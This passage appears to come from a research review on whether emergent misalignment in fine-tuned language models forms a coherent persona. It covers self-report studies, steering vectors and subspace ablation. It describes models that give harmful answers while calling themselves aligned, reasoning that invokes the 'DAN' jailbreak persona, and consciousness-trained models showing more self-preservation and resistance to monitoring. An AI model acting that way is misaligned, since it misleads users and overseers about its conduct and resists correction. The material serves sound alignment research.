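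A changed self-description isn't enough to establish a persona, though. A model trained to swear may correctly report that it swears, but swearing would still be only a feature of its style. The evidence for a persona is stronger when the model also describes aims or values that would explain the trained behavior.

### Reporting a trained habit

Betley and colleagues reported in January 2025 that models can often describe habits that their training data showed but never named. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one of their models learned to write insecure code from examples alone and could state, "The code I write is insecure."

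In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated that study's three experiments with open models. One model learned to prefer gambles to smaller guaranteed rewards, and another learned to write insecure code. The rest learned a game in which they had to get the user to say a secret word without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and counted the answers that correctly described the trained behavior. The gambling model was right every time, the coding model 82–85% of the time, and the word-game models 56–72% of the time.

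Adding one fixed vector to the activations produced these reports about as well as fine-tuning every layer. In a model trained separately on gambling and on insecure code, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, and removing one from the other hardly affected the reports. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for each context.

A vector that makes a model favor risk will probably do so when the model answers any question that mentions risk, including a question about itself. An accurate self-report can therefore accompany a single trait, which is not a persona in the strict sense.

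### Introspection and staying in character

A model that describes itself correctly may have some access to its internal states, which is what people usually mean by introspection. Or it may just be answering as its current character would. Weckauff and colleagues point out that, under the persona selection model, a malicious Assistant can call itself malicious without any introspection.

Introspection is weaker evidence for a persona than staying in character, though it would be the more impressive ability. A model with a set of unrelated bad habits and a good internal monitor could report every habit correctly without having a persona. But a persona should stay in character when asked about itself. Iago, for example, describes his own villainy to the audience fairly accurately, and he can do so without anyone introspecting.

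The evidence that language models introspect is weak. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and the model must represent something about those states, not just use them. The first condition isn't enough because every answer a model gives uses its internal states.

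Singh and colleagues then re-examined an experiment in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Some of the labels came from a classifier trained to separate ethical violations from innocent acts. When Singh and colleagues trained the classifier on scrambled labels, it still defined a direction in the activations, but the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have gotten by always guessing the more common label. So the models had probably been recognizing ethical violations in the text, which doesn't require access to their own activations.

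*Don't Ask* (2026) reports mixed results for numerical ratings. Steering a model along emotional directions changes its ratings of its own state as expected, so the ratings depend on something internal. But asking for a rating also disturbs the state being rated.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the term "self-modeling" for knowledge such as "If I were presented with X, I would respond with Y". Most tests of misaligned models concern self-modeling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that one model can play characters who claim to be conscious and characters who deny it, which disconnects self-reports from the underlying network. This is a serious problem for studying consciousness, but it matters less here because we want to know about the character.

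### Self-assessment before and after realignment

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether self-description follows broad misalignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

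Each model answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and its harmfulness score used only the answer to each prompt that a judge scored as worst. For self-assessment, the models had to say whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on, in four formats. In the oddest format, the model chose between two labels by answering an unrelated question in the language assigned to one of them. Both measures run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful.

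| Stage | Harmfulness | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports can serve as a warning sign alongside behavioral tests. But relying on self-reports alone can make a model seem repaired too soon. Retraining on correct trivia brought self-assessment most of the way back to normal while much of the harmful behavior remained, mainly in the two smaller models.

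Part of the rise in self-assessment scores may also come from the scoring. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.5, and in two of the formats the group scored ambiguous answers as 0.5. The original models start near 0, so anything that makes their answers erratic will raise their scores, which can look like a confession. The insecure-code models' average of 0.36 could easily come from this, since they often gave random replies or wrote unrequested code. The trivia models' average of 0.62 is above 0.5, so it needs another explanation.

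The trivia models may simply have learned to give wrong answers. When an ordinary assistant has to describe itself as "good" or "evil", the obvious right answer is "good", so a model in the habit of answering wrongly would choose "evil". Retraining on correct answers would remove the habit, and the self-assessment would recover, as it did. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to describe itself as misaligned without introspecting, but a habit of wrong answers wouldn't need to involve self-description. Researchers could check by asking the model whether it runs on electricity or steam. If it answers "steam", its choice of "evil" is weak evidence of introspection.

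### Coherent and inverted models

In April 2026 Weckauff and colleagues looked for the same correspondence in Qwen 2.5 32B and found it in only half of their models. They fine-tuned a copy on each of six harmful datasets: bad medical, legal and security advice, risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and insecure code. Then they asked the models 350 provocative questions and counted the answers that a judge scored above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

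To test self-description, they showed each model descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it resembled more in its "values, tendencies, and typical behaviour". One system was cautious and challenged harmful stereotypes, while the other might, for example, regard gender equality as unnecessary. They used 150 such pairs, varied which description came first, and took the majority of ten answers for each pair.

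In another task, the model saw one of its answers to the 350 questions next to an alternative and had to pick the one it would be more likely to produce. The group repeated both tasks with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description (Qwen) | Same (Llama) | Claimed its own harmful answers (Qwen) | Same (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
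| Sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| Medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 88% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 14% | 25% |
| Security advice | 0% | 10% | Mostly disowned them | 30% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 14% | Mostly disowned them | 41% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the top half of the table "coherent-persona" models because their self-descriptions match their harmful behavior. They call the others "inverted-persona" models. Harmfulness doesn't separate the two groups of Qwen models. Judged by the worst of ten answers to each question, the coherent models gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions, and the inverted models did so for 65% (insecure code), 92% (legal advice) and 97% (security advice).

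The task of recognizing one's own answers adds less evidence than it seems to. The group had the original Qwen write a harmless alternative to each harmful answer and a harmful alternative to each harmless one, so the model was always choosing between a harmful answer and a safe one. The coherent models usually picked the harmful answer, even when they had written the safe one, and the inverted models usually picked the safe answer. Making this choice is nearly the same as saying which AI the model resembles, so the two tasks should agree.

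The 65% figure is also less damning than it looks, because it counts the worst of ten answers to each question. A model that gave a harmful answer 10% of the time to every question would give at least one in ten tries for about 65% of the questions, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Some questions provoke more harm than others, so the true rate for a single answer must be somewhat above 10%. Even so, the insecure-code model may be harmless most of the time, in which case it is right to say that its typical behavior resembles the cautious system. The same calculation gives at least 30% for the security model, which is harder to reconcile with its self-description. Researchers could settle this by asking each model how often it would answer a given question harmfully, then comparing its estimate with the rate in a large enough sample of its answers.

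The models' self-descriptions also depended on how the group asked. The inverted models always identified with the aligned AI in one task, but on the earlier study's four-format questionnaire they scored between 0.28 and 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Noise could explain the higher scores too, because random answers again average 0.5.

In another experiment, the models predicted the score that a judge would give their answers. All six overestimated the harm in their safe answers and underestimated it in their harmful ones. A "malicious" character with a warped sense of what is normal might make these errors, but so would any model that guesses near the middle of the scale. Weckauff and colleagues rightly draw no strong conclusion from this result.

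### Lying, self-righteousness or no self-view

An inverted model may still have a persona. A malicious character might well lie about being malicious, and another might sincerely think itself good, as many harmful people do. In both cases the model would choose the aligned description, and the mismatch between description and behavior would be part of the character.

The trouble with this defense is that it makes self-description useless as a test. If calling oneself evil is evidence for an evil persona, and calling oneself good is evidence for a deceitful or self-righteous one, no answer could count against a persona. Researchers have to say in advance which character they expect and what else it would do. These are reasonable predictions:

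| Explanation for "I am aligned" | Shown its own harmful answer | Asked by someone who approves of harm | Does the model represent its claim as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows better and is lying | Disowns it | Admits to harmful aims | No |
| It believes that its harmful behavior is good | Claims and defends it | Insists that it is good | Yes |
| It has no new view of itself, and the old Assistant's description survives | Disowns it | Repeats the old description | Probably yes |

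The inverted models mostly disowned their harmful answers, which counts against the idea that they are self-righteous. Someone who sincerely believes in traditional gender roles would recognize those views and stand by them.

Lying is harder to exclude. But these models gave openly prejudiced or dangerous answers whenever a question provoked them, which a model trying to hide its behavior would probably avoid. I think it's more likely that their descriptions of themselves as balanced are left over from before their behavior changed. Weckauff and colleagues lean the same way, suggesting that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without much affecting those behind self-report. The most direct test, which nobody has yet run, would vary whether the person asking would welcome a confession. A lying model's answer should depend on the audience, whereas a leftover description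 should stay roughly the same.

Researchers can also test a model's self-description with truth classifiers, which are trained on the model's activations to distinguish statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) applied several to open models that deny being sentient, and found no sign that the models were lying. In *LLMs Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found evidence pointing the other way. They prompted a Llama model to attend to its own processing, and it claimed experience much more often when they suppressed internal features related to deception and role-play. Amplifying the same features reduced the claims. The methods and prompts differ, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat any one lie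 detector as decisive. Whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true is a separate question about its internal geometry.

Weckauff and colleagues also examined their models' activations. At every eighth layer, they found one direction for harmful behavior, using harmful and harmless answers, and another for self-assessment, using answers in which the model called itself misaligned or aligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model, and classifiers trained on one kind of activation didn't reliably predict the other. The researchers see this as preliminary evidence that the network encodes behavior and self-assessment separately, which would let one change without the other.

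That may be true, but it can't explain why some models are coherent and others inverted, because the directions were just as perpendicular in the coherent models. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The tasks were also very different, since the harmfulness questions called for open answers and the self-assessment questions mostly called for a label or a number. The self-assessment classifier was nearly perfect from the eighth layer onward, so I suspect it was partly detecting which word or number the model had written. A fairer comparison would collect both kinds of activation from answers in the same format.

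### Which character the model names

In every test so far, somebody asked the model about itself, but reasoning models sometimes describe themselves without being asked. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding either insecure code or inaccurate replies about health, law or car maintenance. The original model's reasoning often mentions its role as ChatGPT. After the training, some of the reasoning mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona", an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known trick for getting ChatGPT to ignore its rules. The models rewarded for bad advice mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than the models rewarded for good advice did.

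The model's description of itself as a bad boy is some of the best evidence that a character is involved. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which gives it only a score, so it had no villain's text to copy. The idea of a bad boy must have come from what it had already learned.

But a model that reasons about answering as DAN may be playing a role because it expects the role to earn a reward. The names the model uses also vary. They all suggest a recognizable type, an assistant that enjoys breaking rules, but we can't tell from them whether the same beliefs and values recur each time.

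In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. They counted how often the answer included the right name or developer, and grouped the answers by meaning. An intact Assistant should give the right name and nearly the same answer each time, while a new character in full control should consistently give a wrong name. Most of the models fit neither pattern. They often failed to identify themselves correctly, and their answers fell into dozens of distinct groups.

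The insecure-code version of GPT-4.1 was an exception, keeping its identity until Tagade and colleagues told it to respond as a Python string, the same kind of cue that brings out its misaligned answers. But like nearly all the other models, it had largely lost the ability to pick out its own summary of a news article from a pair. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment destabilizes the Assistant's character instead of installing a coherent misaligned one.

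Their conclusion agrees with Costa and Vicente's account of persona-model collapse. But much of that collapse also followed harmless training, so the loss of self-recognition should also be checked in models given harmless training. "Who are you?" mostly tests whether a model knows its name. A model could call itself something different in every conversation and still have the same spiteful outlook, which would satisfy the strict definition of a persona. Asking it 100 times what it wants, or whom it admires, would be a better test of whether its outlook stays the same.

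### Changing the self-description first

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by training a model to describe itself differently and seeing whether other dispositions follow. Chua and colleagues did this in *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), using 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious and to have feelings while still saying that it is an AI. According to Weckauff and colleagues, who reused the data, this shifted a group of preferences. The trained model was more concerned about preserving its identity, more resistant to monitoring and keener on autonomy. It disliked changes to its persona and reported more empathy toward humans.

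A general shift toward bad behavior can't explain that combination of a virtue with a worrying trait. A being that thinks it has feelings might plausibly have both. The finding also agrees with Hunter's spillover results, where training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation in all three. But stated preferences are partly self-descriptions, so the case for a persona depends on whether the model also acts on them.

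The effects on misaligned models depended on the order of training. Weckauff and colleagues trained models on the consciousness data and on harmful advice about finance, medicine or sports, in both orders. When the consciousness training came first, the models called themselves more misaligned after the harmful training, but their answers were no more harmful. When the consciousness training came second, harmful answers and self-assessed misalignment both fell. A control dataset in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers about as much. Perhaps training on any text in which an assistant discusses its nature as an AI moves the model back toward its ordinary character.

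Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmful data, which in this case expressed unpopular tastes in art, and mixed in answers to Chua's consciousness prompts. This reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary helpful conversations did. When they also instructed the model during training to be a malicious assistant, it still learned the unpopular tastes, but with negligible misalignment.

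Researchers also trained models to recognize their own writing before exposing them to harmful data. Of four preparatory treatments, only this one reduced misalignment on all four measures in GPT-4.1. It was also the most consistent treatment across the other models, although its advantage was modest. Training with randomly assigned labels, which confuses a model about which text is its own, made the later misalignment worse. Those labels contain nothing malicious, so imitation of bad content alone can't easily explain the result. But noisy training could weaken the Assistant in many ways that have little to do with its view of itself.

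The most direct test trained GPT-4.1 on self-reports from a misaligned copy, which produced at least as much misalignment as training on the original harmful dataset. If a description of a character is enough to produce its behavior, the two are closely linked inside the model. But Hunter's group showed that even ordinary answers can carry the traits of the model that wrote them, so isolating the effect of the description would require a control model trained on the misaligned copy's answers to neutral questions.

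### Questionnaires across many models

Outside emergent misalignment, models' descriptions of themselves generally match their behavior poorly. Earlier studies used questionnaires designed for people, which critics could call unsuitable for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoided this objection by using 300 new items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts and had AI judges and 151 people rate the models' behavior. The people rated a sample of 300 replies.

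The models' self-reports on the questionnaire correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The questionnaire passed the usual internal checks and yielded five stable factors. About half of its direct items were reverse-keyed, so a general tendency to agree can't fully explain the low correlation. Unreliable raters don't explain it either, since people and AI judges agreed with each other at 0.51.

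Caution is the most informative case because human raters agreed about it most reliably. Their ratings correlated with the models' self-reports at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, although self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. With only 25 models, the estimates for single factors are rough, but the overall gap is too large to be sampling error.

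Contreras also found that on one factor, roughly how engaged and adaptable a model is, self-reports agreed much better with AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), though the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. If the difference is real, it is a problem for studies like that of Vaugrante and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 to judge how harmful the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 were.

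*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) found a similar gap using questionnaires and tasks from human psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Across 12 models, only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction seen in people, which is about what chance would give. Only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, at 82%.

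They then told the models to be agreeable. The models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they were hardly more likely to give up their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Weckauff's inverted models changed their behavior but kept most of their old self-description. A role and a fine-tuned disposition can therefore fail the same test in opposite ways, and a questionnaire alone would have singled out the role, even though it was the fine-tuned models whose behavior had changed.

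Comparing different models isn't quite the same as testing a persona, however. Contreras asked whether the model that calls itself most cautious is the most cautious. Post-training may teach every assistant to describe itself in similarly flattering terms, which would undermine that comparison even if each model's self-description responded to changes in its own behavior. Vaugrante and Weckauff provide more relevant evidence because they followed one model through fine-tuning. In their work, whether the model's self-description fits its behavior depends on what the model learned from.

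## Whether one intervention moves many traits

Traits that change together may have a common cause, or each may respond separately to the same training. Comparing finished models can't settle which, because both possibilities can produce the same scores. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing something inside the network and measuring which traits change. If hostility, dishonesty and recklessness depend on one upstream cause, changing that cause should change all three, while changing only the hostility should not affect the other two.

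### Common causes and blunt interventions

Influenza causes fever, coughing and aching muscles. An effective antiviral drug relieves all three, whereas an ice bath lowers the fever but does nothing for the cough. Together, these results suggest that the symptoms share a cause. The drug's success alone would be weaker evidence, since a general anesthetic also stops the coughing and the complaints about sore muscles, and that doesn't show that the two symptoms come from whatever the anesthetic acts on. Philosophers of science call an intervention like the anesthetic "fat-handed" because it affects several things at once.

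Steering can be fat-handed too. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's score on each trait is the dot product of its activation **h** with a direction **w** for that trait. Steering with α**v** then raises the score by α(**w** · **v**). Suppose also that hostility and dishonesty have perpendicular directions **w**₁ and **w**₂, each of length one, so steering along one doesn't change the other's score. The vector **v** = (**w**₁ + **w**₂)/√2 also has length one, and it raises both scores by 0.71α. Hostility and dishonesty would then rise together at every steering strength, although they have no common cause. A researcher can easily create such a vector by accident, because if the hostile replies they collect also contain lies, the average difference in activations between hostile and friendly replies will include both directions.

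Comparing several interventions helps show whether a single quantity drives all the traits. If one quantity *F* does, and trait *i* changes by λᵢ for each unit of *F*, then dishonesty (trait 2) always changes λ₂/λ₁ times as much as hostility (trait 1), no matter which intervention changed *F*. If a steering vector instead blends separate directions for separate traits, the ratio depends on the blend and will differ between vectors. Researchers therefore need to score the traits separately and steer with more than one vector. They also need random vectors of the same size as a control, because any large disturbance might break a fragile habit such as refusing harmful requests.

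It is harder to change one trait without touching its causes. Fine-tuning a model on spiteful replies doesn't change spite alone if the replies also show other vices, which may be one reason Hunter and colleagues found asymmetric spillover.

### Turning misalignment up and down

Wang and colleagues ran the widest search for a controlling direction. They took the 1,000 sparse autoencoder latents whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, then kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. Picking the best ten of a thousand makes some success likely, so it is more convincing that steering misaligned models in the opposite direction along these latents reduced misalignment.

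The toxic persona latent also seems to become active before the harmful answers appear, not merely to reflect them. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though the models still scored 0% on misalignment. It was not very active in the models that became incoherent after fine-tuning on human-written data, even though the grader marked some of their answers as misaligned. A latent that simply tracked misalignment scores would have stayed low in the first case and risen in the second.

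But the ten latents do not all act through a single cause. When the team scored different kinds of misbehavior separately, steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. The ratio between the two behaviors therefore depends on which latent a researcher turns up, and that would not happen if they all acted through one cause. No fine-tuned model's profile of misbehavior matched that of any single latent, either.

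In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They read descriptions of the latents that fine-tuning had changed most, chose 25 to 39 per model that seemed related to villainy, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes, and steered the model with each one. About 20% of these latents, four to nine per model, caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of the answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on harmful data made at most 35% misaligned.

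As a control, they also steered three of the models with 50 latents picked at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened. Even at their most effective steering strengths, the random latents produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. An arbitrary disturbance therefore doesn't make a model malicious. However, how much fine-tuning had strengthened a latent did not predict how much misalignment it caused, so a large change in a latent's activity is a poor guide to whether it drives the behavior.

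The misaligned answers also differed in kind. On the same prompt, one latent in Gemma 2 led to fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, another to strict rules about how men and women should behave, and a third to the rhetoric of mass mobilization. It would be odd to call these one character, even though all three have something to do with control.

In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that caused the most misalignment did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned models. Other latents worked well, including some that have little to do with villains. Turning up a Gemma 2 latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment in the medical model from 27.5% to 1.25%. This does not necessarily mean that a lack of politeness had caused the misalignment. Many changes can disrupt a harmful answer without reversing its cause, so a latent's ability to cause a behavior is better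 evidence that it is the source than its ability to prevent that behavior.

### How specific persona vectors are

Researchers can build a vector for a trait they have already named, instead of searching for latents. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues built what they called persona vectors by prompting a model to exhibit a trait or to suppress it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's group made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and showed that the vectors could predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

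Their method can also keep a model from acquiring a trait. In preventative steering, researchers add the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether Chen's procedure, unchanged, affected anything other than the trait. They fine-tuned three open models on data that showed hallucination, applying the hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Without steering, the fine-tuned models expressed the trained trait at 89–100%.

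| Model | Hallucination at strength 3 | Harmful compliance, unsteered | Harmful compliance at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals more than hallucination. Most of the effect on refusals appeared at strengths of 1.25 or less, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Scores on a standard knowledge test hardly changed, so someone who checked only knowledge and hallucination would have missed the largest effect.

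These results don't quite show that hallucination and harmful compliance share a cause. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, and anything that interfered with that fine-tuning would have restored them. Tang and colleagues did not test a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect is specific to this vector. Hallucination scores were also so close to 100% that a real change may not have shown up.

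The sycophancy vector was more specific, at least on the two smaller models. It reduced sycophancy to 28% on Llama and 60% on the smaller Qwen, while safety scores changed modestly and in inconsistent directions. On the larger Qwen, sycophancy fell only to 76%, and compliance with unsafe prompts on one benchmark rose from 42% to 59%, even as another safety measure improved. A vector can therefore be fairly specific in one model and not in another, and you can't tell which from its name alone.

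Very different vectors can also move the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, that were not built to target sycophancy. The best of these had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on a Gemma model and 98% on a Qwen model, although the role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-built one. One would expect this if the skeptic vector produces a character who, among other things, doesn't flatter people. But to show that, researchers would also have to check for a skeptic's other habits, such as asking for evidence or doubting good news.

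Steering sometimes changes mainly the intended trait. The vectors for nervousness and carelessness have a correlation of 0.60, but when Feng and colleagues steered with only the nervousness vector, nervousness changed much more than carelessness at every strength they tried.

### A number for leakage

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, tried to put a single number on such side effects. They steered 13 open models toward and away from each Big Five trait at ten strengths and scored all five traits from the models' answers to imagined situations, such as coming across children throwing rocks at a dog. For a target trait *i* and another trait *j*, they computed the correlation between the two scores as the strength increased. *M*ᵢⱼ is the average of that correlation for steering toward the trait and for steering away from it. Their measure of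 leakage is

λ = (1/5) Σᵢ [ (1/4) Σ_{j≠i} |*M*ᵢⱼ| ],

which averages the size of these correlations over the other four traits and then over the five targets. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, λ was 0.7 and 0.6. Among three Qwen3 models it ranged from 0.4 to 0.7.

This value doesn't show that there is a lot of leakage, because a correlation doesn't measure how far a trait moves. Blas and colleagues interpret λ as how far the other traits move for each unit of steering. But if steering raises agreeableness from 3.0 to 5.0 while openness rises in exact proportion from 3.0 to 3.1, their correlation is 1, even though openness barely moved.

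The group's data selection also inflates λ, because they kept only trends that a straight line fitted with an R² of at least 0.75. When two scores both follow steering strength that closely, the correlation between them must be at least 0.5 in size. An *M*ᵢⱼ closer to zero than that can arise only when the two traits move together in one direction of steering and apart in the other. λ can therefore be high even when the side effects are tiny, and a low λ mostly reflects inconsistent side effects.

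About 96% of the targeted traits changed roughly linearly with steering strength, compared with only 56% of the other traits. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability tend to correlate. Steering linked agreeableness with conscientiousness in 10 of the 13 models, but linked emotional stability with conscientiousness in only one. A single good–bad axis should have produced both links, so the side effects of steering seem more varied.

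### Removing a subspace during training

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the latents or vectors either based on the effects of fine-tuning they had already seen or to control a particular trait. Nadaf had the advantage of extracting the subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saving it before any harmful fine-tuning began.

He then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while projecting the subspace out of the activations at every step, so the network could not use it during training. Separately, he added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the harmful data. As a control, he repeated both interventions with random directions.

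| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Project out throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Add to the original model | Misaligned answers rise with strength: 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Project out after fine-tuning, while the model answers | Removes 36% of the misalignment | Random subspace removes none |
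| Stop the weights from changing along the subspace | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without the restriction |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the subspace matters. Removing it from the fine-tuned model eliminated misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions. When Nadaf added it to the original model, at least 98% of the answers remained coherent, and at the highest usable strength that model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions. The subspace partly overlaps with a direction associated with the ordinary Assistant, so he repeated the removal without the overlapping part, and misalignment still fell to 0.0%.

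The random control is a little too weak, however. A random subspace with a handful of dimensions out of 5,120 contains well under 1% of a typical activation's squared length. The persona subspace may contain much more, in which case projecting it out changes the activation more. Nadaf acknowledges that he did not run a control matched for the squared length removed.

Nadaf also reports that projecting out the subspace removed the behavior he had trained the model to show. Fine-tuning had taught it to give reckless advice in one field, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000. We would expect this if the traits had a common cause. If reckless medical advice is just one thing that a reckless character does, a model that can't become the character won't give the advice. But we would also expect it if the intervention simply forced every answer to be safe. The score can't be used to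 tell these explanations apart because it comes from the same ratings as misalignment, so anything that makes all the answers look safe will push it to zero. Nadaf says he can't tell whether he removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to represent a character at all.

A related experiment points toward the second possibility. Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights within another set of directions, which he had found by comparing misaligned models. This reduced broad misalignment somewhat, but it also damaged the model's ability to depict a capable villain on request. His measure of that ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while a random restriction left it at 9.56. The restriction therefore did not separate broad misalignment from the ability to write a villain.

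Removing the subspace works much less well after fine-tuning. Projecting it out while the fine-tuned model answered left about two-thirds of the misalignment in place. The model may need the subspace to learn the disposition but rely on it less to express it, or projecting it out at that stage may just be a weaker operation.

Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the finished weights also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions, but this was only 0.3% of the total change. In another, he cleared the subspace from the weights and then tried to bring the misalignment back by steering. The edited model became misaligned at the same strength as the unedited one, and about 97% of the subspace had re-formed inside the region he had cleared. He tried only one way of translating the activation subspace into weights, so the failures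 show that this translation was wrong, but another edit might still work.

Nadaf's experiments all used a single misalignment score, averaged over many questions, as the outcome. They therefore show that one intervention controls harmful answers across many topics, but not whether it makes a model more dishonest, spiteful and power-seeking in the proportions one would expect of a particular character.

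### Transplanting the direction

A direction that controls one model might be specific to that model. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions and 0.38% for an unrelated sentiment direction.

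The effect was small, fewer than two extra misaligned answers per hundred, but it appeared on all eight test questions. Since the recipient model had never been trained on the harmful data, at least part of the direction's effect must come from structure both models acquired in pretraining.

Drake and Eberstadt also projected a persona direction out of a model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Its misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing a direction found in a model trained on insecure code did not help the medical model. If both kinds of training had produced the same persona, the code direction should have worked too. They conclude that the persona directions from different kinds of harmful data are only partly shared.

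Drake and Eberstadt's most surprising result came from steering a smaller model away from the direction during medical fine-tuning, which raised misalignment from 24% to 50%. Steering with random directions left the rate at or below its usual level, and the result held in all three training runs. They suggest that subtracting the direction creates a deficit, which the model makes up for by learning more of the trait. Chen's preventative steering does the reverse, adding the vector so that the model has less to learn.

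That explanation also helps reconcile the result with Nadaf's, because projecting out a subspace removes it, while steering only shifts the activation along it, and training can counteract that shift. Inferring causes from an intervention during training is therefore risky, because the model adapts to the intervention, and a vector can have the opposite effect from the one it has when added to a finished model.

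### Five vectors and one axis

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) shows how an intervention can move several traits without any character behind them. Yap built vectors for five traits in a Qwen 3.5 model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. He then ran the model as an agent on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, it mostly asked for help.

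Yap scored each trait by counting actions. Autonomy was 1 if the model never asked the user anything during a task and 0 otherwise, and deference was the reverse. Tool use was the number of other tool calls, persistence the number of turns, and risk-taking the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation.

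The last column is a specificity ratio, which is the size of a vector's effect on its own trait divided by the size of its largest effect on any other trait. A ratio well above 1 means that the vector mostly affects the trait it is named for. The persistence vector has an effect of size 0.52 on persistence and 1.29 on autonomy, its largest effect on another trait, so its ratio is 0.52/1.29 ≈ 0.40.

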